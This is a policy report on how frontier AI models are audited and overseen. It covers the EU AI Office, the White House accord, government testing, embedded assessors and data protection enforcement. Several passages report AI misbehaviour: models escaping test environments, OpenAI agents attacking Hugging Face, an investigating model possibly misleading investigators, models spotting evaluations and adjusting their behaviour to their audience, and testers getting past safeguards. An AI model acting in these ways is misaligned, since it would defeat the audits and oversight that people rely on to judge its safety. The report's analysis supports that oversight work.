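The rules apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep the required documents and deal with the Office. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement unless their model poses systemic risk.

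The Commission has considerable leverage over companies with large European sales, such as OpenAI and Google. It has much less over a foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights for free and has no assets in Europe, because such a laboratory could ignore both a fine and a recall.

If a developer sells in both Illinois and the EU, the AI Office does not have to accept its Illinois audit, because the AI Act has no provision for recognizing other countries' audits of general-purpose models. The Act does allow agreements with other countries about who may certify high-risk AI systems. The AI Office could still request the full Illinois audit report under Article 91 and use it as evidence.

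The report's findings on internal controls and security would be useful to the Office, but the auditor may never test the model, so the audit would not replace the outside evaluation that the Code of Practice requires. Illinois also covers fewer models than the EU. An assessment under the proposed FRONTIER Act would be closer to what the EU wants, although the Office would not have to accept the assessment's safety standard.

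Test results are easier to reuse than conclusions. If evaluators get past Heron's safeguards in three of 200 attempts, that result applies in both Illinois and Brussels as long as both have the same version of the model. Larkfield could hire one qualified team, include its results in the report to the AI Office and give them to its Illinois auditor. This would save scarce experts' time and still let each government decide whether three successes were too many.

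Formal recognition would require more trust. Since 2019, the EU and the United States have generally relied on each other's inspections of human medicine factories, but only after years of assessing each other's inspectorates. A similar agreement on AI audits would need auditors whom a public body has examined, and Illinois does not require auditors to be examined in this way.

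## What do audits amount to where they are voluntary?

Until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, no US law makes a frontier developer hire an outside auditor. Outsiders examine American models with the developers' permission, under a pledge to the president, an agreement with a government testing institute or a contract with a nonprofit.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The text fills one page and asks for four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

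1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
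4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Listed companies organize their accounting in much the same way. The first layer mentions hacking because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day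 of accelerating ambition*).

Microsoft and Amazon also develop general-purpose models but did not sign. Meta signed, although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports.

The accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates below, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model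 safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and authority |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they examine and when they must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully in place |
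| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

A company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for its controls, so the two may sign a contract without knowing which standards the auditor will apply. The company could then write standards that it knows it already meets. The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

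The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal adds that the companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient for both sides, but officials may find it harder to notice if one member is falling behind.

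### Who counts as an auditor?

The accord does not define independence or say how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. A firm could also help design a developer's controls and then audit them. To prevent this kind of conflict, US law bars the auditors of listed companies from most consulting for the same client.

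Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but the gaps she describes are real. Another practitioner similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

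The accord leaves companies free to define what Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, calls "the scope and scale of their own oversight". Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, had signed it. On December 31 Larkfield could hire a small consultancy to check whether its on-call engineer has a procedure for reporting incidents. The consultancy could take two years, never test the Heron model and give its report only to Larkfield's board. A rival could give specialists full access to its newest model for six months and publish everything they found. Both companies would have met the deadline for hiring an auditor.

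None of the four layers requires a company to send the auditor's report to the government or publish it. A hospital choosing between Larkfield and its rival might learn only that both had an auditor. Illinois will at least require a public summary.

The commitments may still have some legal force. US consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely told customers it had hired an independent auditor could face action from the Federal Trade Commission. But that would only deter lies about the audit. A company could hire a weak auditor without breaking any promise, as long as it was truthful about whom it had hired.

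The accord has one advantage over much of the existing law, which is that its controls apply during training. An auditor who assesses them should therefore look at models that the company has not released and may never release.

### Testing by the British and American governments

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models themselves instead of supervising auditors. Neither is a regulator, and neither can force a company to hand over a model.

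The British institute opened in November 2023. That month, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The following April, Politico reported that several of them had not yet given the institute this access. CAISI works under agreements with developers. It signed the first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The two companies promised access to major new models before and after release, but the announcement set no minimum length of access.

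The two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports came out after the models were released, four weeks after in Claude's case. They described the tests as limited in time and resources and included no judgment on whether the model was fit to release. According to the Claude report, American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods.

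Government testing has led companies to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The same month, Anthropic reported that one attack found by the government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards.

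Neither company's account describes a postponed release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28, 2026 over safety concerns, but Rugaber and colleagues do not connect that decision with any outside test. The evidence therefore shows that government testers can find faults that developers missed and later fix, but not that testers can keep a model off the market when its developer wants to sell it.

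These accounts also come from the companies, which are more likely to publicize a flaw they fixed quickly than one they did not fix. The British institute was still testing unreleased models in late 2026. One was a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which the institute discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Early access under the June 2026 order

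Trump set up another route to government testing on June 2, 2026, when he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The government helps choose these partners, which can use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do.

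The 30 days end when the first customers get the model, which can be before the public release. If Larkfield planned to give Heron to several banks and power companies on May 1 and to the public on June 1, officials could start testing on April 1, two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so Larkfield could offer three days or none.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Automated hacking tests might take only days, but experts who need to learn how a new model behaves and design attacks for it would struggle to finish in two weeks.

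The order also covers models only on the basis of their cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The order does not mention CAISI, though the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is among the officials to be consulted. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the framework, but did not disclose the document, the tests or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret in September. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because they could guide attackers or help a developer train its model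 to do well on them, but that reason does not apply to the start date or the rules on which models are exempt.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) nevertheless reported one exemption from the plan, for lower-cost "open" models. Such models are probably less dangerous than the best closed ones, but testing them before release is especially valuable because their developers cannot recall them.

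Companies may also feel less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests, because the government is an important customer. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes technology companies proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts. Ropes & Gray (2026), in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, calls the order "voluntary in form" but thinks it builds significant institutions for testing models before release.

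Those institutions may not last. According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, Trump in January 2025 revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers. A later president could cancel the 2026 order just as easily.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers went further in late 2026 and let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, which studies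 their inner workings.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | The assessors publish independently |
| Redactions and delays | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
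| Legal duty to continue | None | None |

METR appears to have broader access at Anthropic, while OpenAI has brought in a wider range of skills. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Neither company can simply suppress an embarrassing report, which is better than an audit that only the board sees.

Redactions are harder to judge because a reader cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or the most damaging finding. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let a public official check redactions, but the companies' arrangements do not, so readers depend on the assessor to object if the company removes too much.

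Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work full time in large banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot choose them or send them away. Anthropic chose METR and could decide not to renew the arrangement. The assessors have some protection because expelling METR would attract attention, but narrowing their access a little each year might not.

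METR's role at both companies also shows how few organizations can do this work. METR can compare the two rivals' practices, which few outsiders can do. But if its relationships with both broke down, no obvious replacement would have the same experience.

An embedded assessor might also satisfy the White House accord, which accepts an "auditor or evaluator". Anthropic and OpenAI could argue that they had already met the December 31 deadline when the task force set it. Whether METR's work amounts to an audit of a company's controls depends on what METR agreed to examine, and the accord has no test for deciding whether the work qualifies.

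### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR also conducted an audit after one of the summer's most serious incidents, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, to establish what the agents had done. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives the details, partly from reporting by TIME.

The inquiry covered the records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At one minute per message, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read them all, so the investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading. They had planned to spend two days on it but took six, and they used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

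A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators reported that they could not rule out that it had lied to them or misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, criticized the field for using unproven tools to make up for a lack of human time.

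METR deserves credit for stating these weaknesses openly, and its account of the attack is still much better than having only OpenAI's. But investigators should treat a summary by a model that might have been involved as a lead to check, especially when no problems are reported. They could have another developer's model read the same records, then have people read a random sample and every passage the two models assessed differently. This would cost more, and OpenAI might be reluctant to show its internal records to a rival's model.

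The computing credits create a milder problem, because a company that funds each inquiry separately can also decide when to stop paying. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the credits to influence the findings, and METR could hardly have read the records so quickly without them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes with public money and can subpoena records. The manufacturer supplies technical help but does not decide whether to investigate. AI has no equivalent body, so METR could investigate only with OpenAI's cooperation.

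### Is an invitation better than a legal right?

Voluntary arrangements have been faster. The accord gave companies about three months to hire an auditor, while Illinois gave developers almost 18 months between signing its law and requiring audits. METR finished its inquiry within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Office, which has the strongest legal powers, was still sending written questions in the autumn.

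Voluntary auditors have sometimes had deeper access too. METR's staff at Anthropic can see far more than Illinois guarantees its auditors. Employees may also speak more freely to an assessor their company invited than to an official whose notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. While nobody knows exactly what a good audit requires, voluntary assessors can change their methods without waiting for a legislature.

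A law can grant deep access without a developer's invitation, however, if legislators write it that way and pay for people to use it. On paper, the AI Office's powers allow at least as much access as Anthropic gave METR, though the Office has yet to announce an evaluation.

Another problem with voluntary access is that companies can withdraw it. The accord followed a series of alarming incidents and came five weeks before the midterm elections, when companies had strong reasons to look cooperative. They may be less willing to grant access in a quieter year, or when an assessor's findings threaten a launch worth billions of dollars. Assessors know this and may soften their reports to keep their access.

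A second weakness is that the companies most in need of an audit are the least likely to volunteer. Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outsiders whose findings could embarrass them. A developer that has worse security and doesn't want it examined can decline, and its customers would have only the developer's own account to rely on.

Voluntary access is a good way to learn how to audit frontier models, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will audit them. Legislators could set a minimum right of access for a qualified auditor and leave developers free to offer more. This would change little for Anthropic, which already lets METR see more than Illinois will require, but it would prevent a less willing developer from shutting auditors out.

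## What must auditors see, and can their tests be trusted?

An auditor who can only question a finished chatbot may find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that there is none. Auditors can reach firmer conclusions if they can also remove the safeguards, read the training records and interview staff. That kind of audit costs more and gives the auditor more confidential information that could leak.

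### What each kind of access allows

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, gives an auditor black-box access to its Heron model, which means the auditor can send requests to the finished version and read the replies. The auditor can then prove that a fault exists if, for example, Heron gives out working instructions for a weapon. A refusal is harder to interpret, because Heron may lack the knowledge or may have safeguards that hide it.

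Testing a version without safeguards separates these two cases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have such versions because they show what an attacker could obtain if the safeguards failed. Without safeguards, Heron answered 70% of difficult virology questions. That score is a minimum estimate of its ability, since more skilful testers might elicit better answers.

White-box access covers a model's internal workings, including its weights and the calculations it performs as it answers, while gray-box access covers only some of these. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access lets auditors devise stronger attacks, study how a model reaches its answers and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. A thief who stole the weights could do the same, so an audit without white-box access may underestimate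 the damage a theft would cause.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how the developer trained and deployed the model. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a digital rights group, cites their paper for this point. With Larkfield's training records, an auditor could check whether Heron's training data included the virology questions, which would make its score misleading. The auditor could also compare the computing power Larkfield used with the amount its disclosed projects needed. If Larkfield used much more, it might have trained a model it did not disclose.

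Records are of limited use without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people. He thinks an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. He exaggerates, since one incident report can reveal a serious failure, but staff can point out which documents matter and what they omit. Larkfield's files would show that it missed a quarterly threat review, and an engineer might add that managers had cancelled it to meet a launch date.

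### Accurate findings about the wrong thing

An audit can be correct about the part of a company it examined and still mislead readers about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. At Larkfield, they might look like this:

- The auditor tests the public version of Heron while a riskier version, with wider permissions, runs inside the company.
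- After the test, Larkfield relaxes a filter or connects Heron to a new tool. The model is the same, but it can now do more harm.
- Heron refuses a harmful request in a single chat. A program that breaks the request into small steps gets the full answer.
- Larkfield protects its public service well but stores the weights on poorly protected servers. A thief could copy them and run Heron without any safeguards.

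Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The examples justify that breadth, but such a broad audit is much slower and harder to staff.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits could cover all of this, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates and costs below are their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

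| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes for granted | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some filters off; a little internal information | The company's statements are largely true | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months, at least | Gray-box access; versions with no safeguards; samples of training records; safety cases; staff from several departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
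| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to every model; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and surprise inspections | Nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

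An **AAL-1** audit can reveal dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. An auditor might report, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers would learn little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call this an audit, but they considered it the best anyone in AI had achieved. They recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI.

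**AAL-2** auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should catch careless safety work, or a company that reports only its best results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that built a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art. An AAL-2 audit would probably uncover Larkfield's missed review, but it might not find a secret model if the auditor sampled other parts of the company.

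At **AAL-3**, auditors have access to the whole company, follow major decisions as they happen, and track computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer pays them, and an oversight body reads their full reports. The auditors would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say that a person who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

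**AAL-4** is meant for that degree of distrust. For example, the United States and China might agree on safety rules and each want proof that the other was complying. Separate teams would check chips for tampering and verify records of what the chips had computed. Informants could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Governments would probably have to take part.

The timetable for the two highest levels assumes heavy investment that would have had to begin soon after January 2026. AAL-2 should be feasible by now if the estimate was right. METR's access at Anthropic may well be deep enough for AAL-2, but the level also depends on what METR's staff check and how. Auditors could adopt the labels immediately. A hospital that saw "AAL-1" on a report would then know that the auditor had accepted much of what the company said without verifying it.

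### Why a passed test is weak evidence of safety

A test may measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out leading developers' approach, notes that questions about pathogens may measure a model's general knowledge of microbiology instead of its ability to help build a weapon, and that a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles. Slight changes in wording can also change a model's answers. The forum adds that results from different assessors are difficult to compare without technical standards.

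People outside the industry also find AI systems hard to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that fixed question sets and short trials reveal little about how a system performs in the real world.

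A test also covers only a tiny share of the requests a model will receive. Even if all 200 attempts to get past Heron's safeguards had failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 150 times. A more skilled attacker could do better, because the calculation assumes attacks like the testers' own.

Recent models also often suspect they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

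A simple calculation shows how much less. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron would misbehave in real use. Assume that a well-behaved model always passes the test and that a badly behaved one passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance that Heron is badly behaved falls from 10% to about 3%:

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.03

If a badly behaved model can recognize the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass only lowers the chance that the model is badly behaved to about 9.5%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it. A failure would still be informative, since in this example only a badly behaved model can fail.

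Some evidence suggests that models adapt to their audience. In August 2026 the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Newer ones no longer do, so an auditor reading the reasoning may not notice the change in behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field does not really know how to solve this.

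Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling random conversations does not help people anticipate problems. Auditors probably need both tests before release, to look for rare dangers, and samples from real use, to check whether the test results hold. Evidence from real use could come too late to prevent a catastrophic failure, though.

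### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deep access. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating a developer's tests may require trade secrets, or technical infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An auditor who holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry one company's ideas to another, even by accident.

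Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive material in a closed testing environment. The auditor could run tests there but not copy the model out, and the developer could not see the tests, so it could not train its model to pass them. For less sensitive material, auditors could use monitored computers or work on the developer's premises. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", small groups that see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Contracts could make auditors liable for leaks, and professional bodies could punish those responsible.

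Some of this technology is unproven at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried combining PySyft software with secure areas on Nvidia chips to protect both the model and the tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive for auditors to read, but the summaries may be misleading. In METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, investigators could not rule out that the model reading the records had misled them.

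Having auditors work on the developer's premises protects secrets but may weaken the auditors' independence. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk there and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors among employees a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating individual auditors would reduce that risk, but some experience would be lost.

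Developers already trust many of their own employees with the secrets an auditor would see, so the risk of theft is a strong reason to control auditors' access but a weak reason to refuse it. If a company withholds something without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as auditors in other fields do. Otherwise the company could hide a fault by calling it confidential.

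### Are there enough people to do the work?

Few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum. METR, one of the best known, had only 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow but could not find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Many other assessors are small and financially fragile, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press.

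Demand for auditors could soon grow much faster than supply. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. If it covered six developers, they would need 18 of these evaluations a year. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that trying to draw out dangerous behaviour takes 10 to 100 people a month per model. At that rate, this part of the evaluations alone would keep between 15 and 150 people busy all year. As of mid-November, legislators from the state's two chambers were still negotiating the final text.

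Audit bodies need a wider range of specialists as well as more staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a specialist for every role on the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. This is too strict for a narrow audit, but an audit of a whole company would need experts in fields such as model training, security, biology and governance. Subcontracting would help a small firm cover more of these fields, but it would not increase the total number of specialists.

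Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost Larkfield about 0.03% of its latest yearly revenue. The actual price may be higher, since paying four people METR's top advertised salary for six months would cost that much. Larkfield could easily afford even $5 million, but a start-up with a powerful model and few sales might not be able to.

AI developers are an obvious source of recruits for audit bodies. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR in 2022. Former employees know where problems tend to go unnoticed, but they may have friends at their old company, own shares in it or hope to return. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.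 He also argues that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

There is some evidence for the last concern. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member behind the state's new auditor laws, told Johnson (2026), for *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. Brundage and colleagues would require waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. This is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of recruits, at least at first.

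Expertise can exist outside the developers, though not yet in every subject. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outsiders are especially helpful in highly specialized or classified areas, where a developer may lack data or expertise. A government weapons scientist judges weapons advice better than most machine-learning engineers do. Government testers have also found flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in Anthropic's safeguards that the companies then fixed. Outside expertise is likely to be scarcest in work that requires experience training a frontier model.

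Reviewing how a company works may be easier to teach. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) wrote interview questions for everyone from a company's leaders to a system's users, and a rubric for grading the answers and other evidence. They tried this method on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. The six experts they interviewed were broadly positive. This early evidence from two narrow tools suggests that people who have never trained a frontier model could learn to do part of an audit, but it does not show that the method would work at a frontier developer.

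Training enough auditors will take time. Irwin reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while private organizations grow. That would be safer than requiring hundreds of audits at once and accepting whoever offers to do them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might pass a quick AAL-1 test and then cite it in court as proof that it had been careful.

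## How does an AI audit body share authority with data protection regulators?

A developer that satisfies the EU's AI Office can still lose its training data, or even its model, because data protection authorities enforce a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers any information about an identifiable person. Neither regulator can overrule the other. The United States has no general data protection authority, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states do parts of that job.

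### Why the two overlap

Developers train general-purpose models on text from the web, which is full of names, complaints and medical histories. A model can repeat some of this text or make false claims about people. In March 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so such a statement may break the law. An Illinois auditor assessing catastrophic risk would have little reason to look for false statements that harm one person's reputation.

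*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights. A model can therefore be safe to use but unlawfully developed.

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can carry out their own data protection audits, demand any information they need and enter a company's premises to inspect its equipment.

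### Italy's case against OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug appeared, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. The Garante suspended the ban in April but ordered changes, including a media campaign to tell Italians how ChatGPT used their data (PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* gives a full timeline).

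In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also faulted OpenAI for not notifying it of the March 2023 breach and not running the earlier campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the penalty the first generative AI fine under the GDPR.

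The Rome court annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, because the Garante no longer had authority over the case (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and in February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognized the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the case to the Irish commission, as other national authorities did with theirs.

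The Garante argued that it kept authority over violations that were already complete. The court disagreed, partly because accepting this argument would have required it to examine the violations before deciding who had authority over them.

The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine, which did not survive in court. It considers the Garante's findings hard to contest but questions the size of the fine, which was almost as large as the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company widely criticized for mass biometric surveillance. *Establish, Then Escape* argues that the court's reasoning is unpersuasive and leaves a gap in enforcement around a product's launch. The concern is justified because a developer could launch first and open an office in the country of its choice once regulators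 start asking questions.

ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish data protection authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Critics have long accused it of being slow, and PPC Land cites a 2018 complaint about Meta that was still in dispute in 2025.

The Garante can still act against companies that have no base in the EU. In July 2026 it imposed a €158,000 fine on Character Technologies, an American company whose users chat with invented characters, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The company's faults included appointing an EU representative late. The GDPR requires a representative only from companies without an EU establishment, so there was presumably no lead authority to take over the case.

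### Ireland's case against X

The Irish authority acted quickly in 2024, when the social network X was using Europeans' public posts to train the Grok model. That August, it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and on September 4 it made the commitment permanent. X paid no fine, and Grok stayed on the market. In April 2025, the authority opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

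The national data protection authorities had no common position on AI models when the court case ended. That day, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR, to adopt one.

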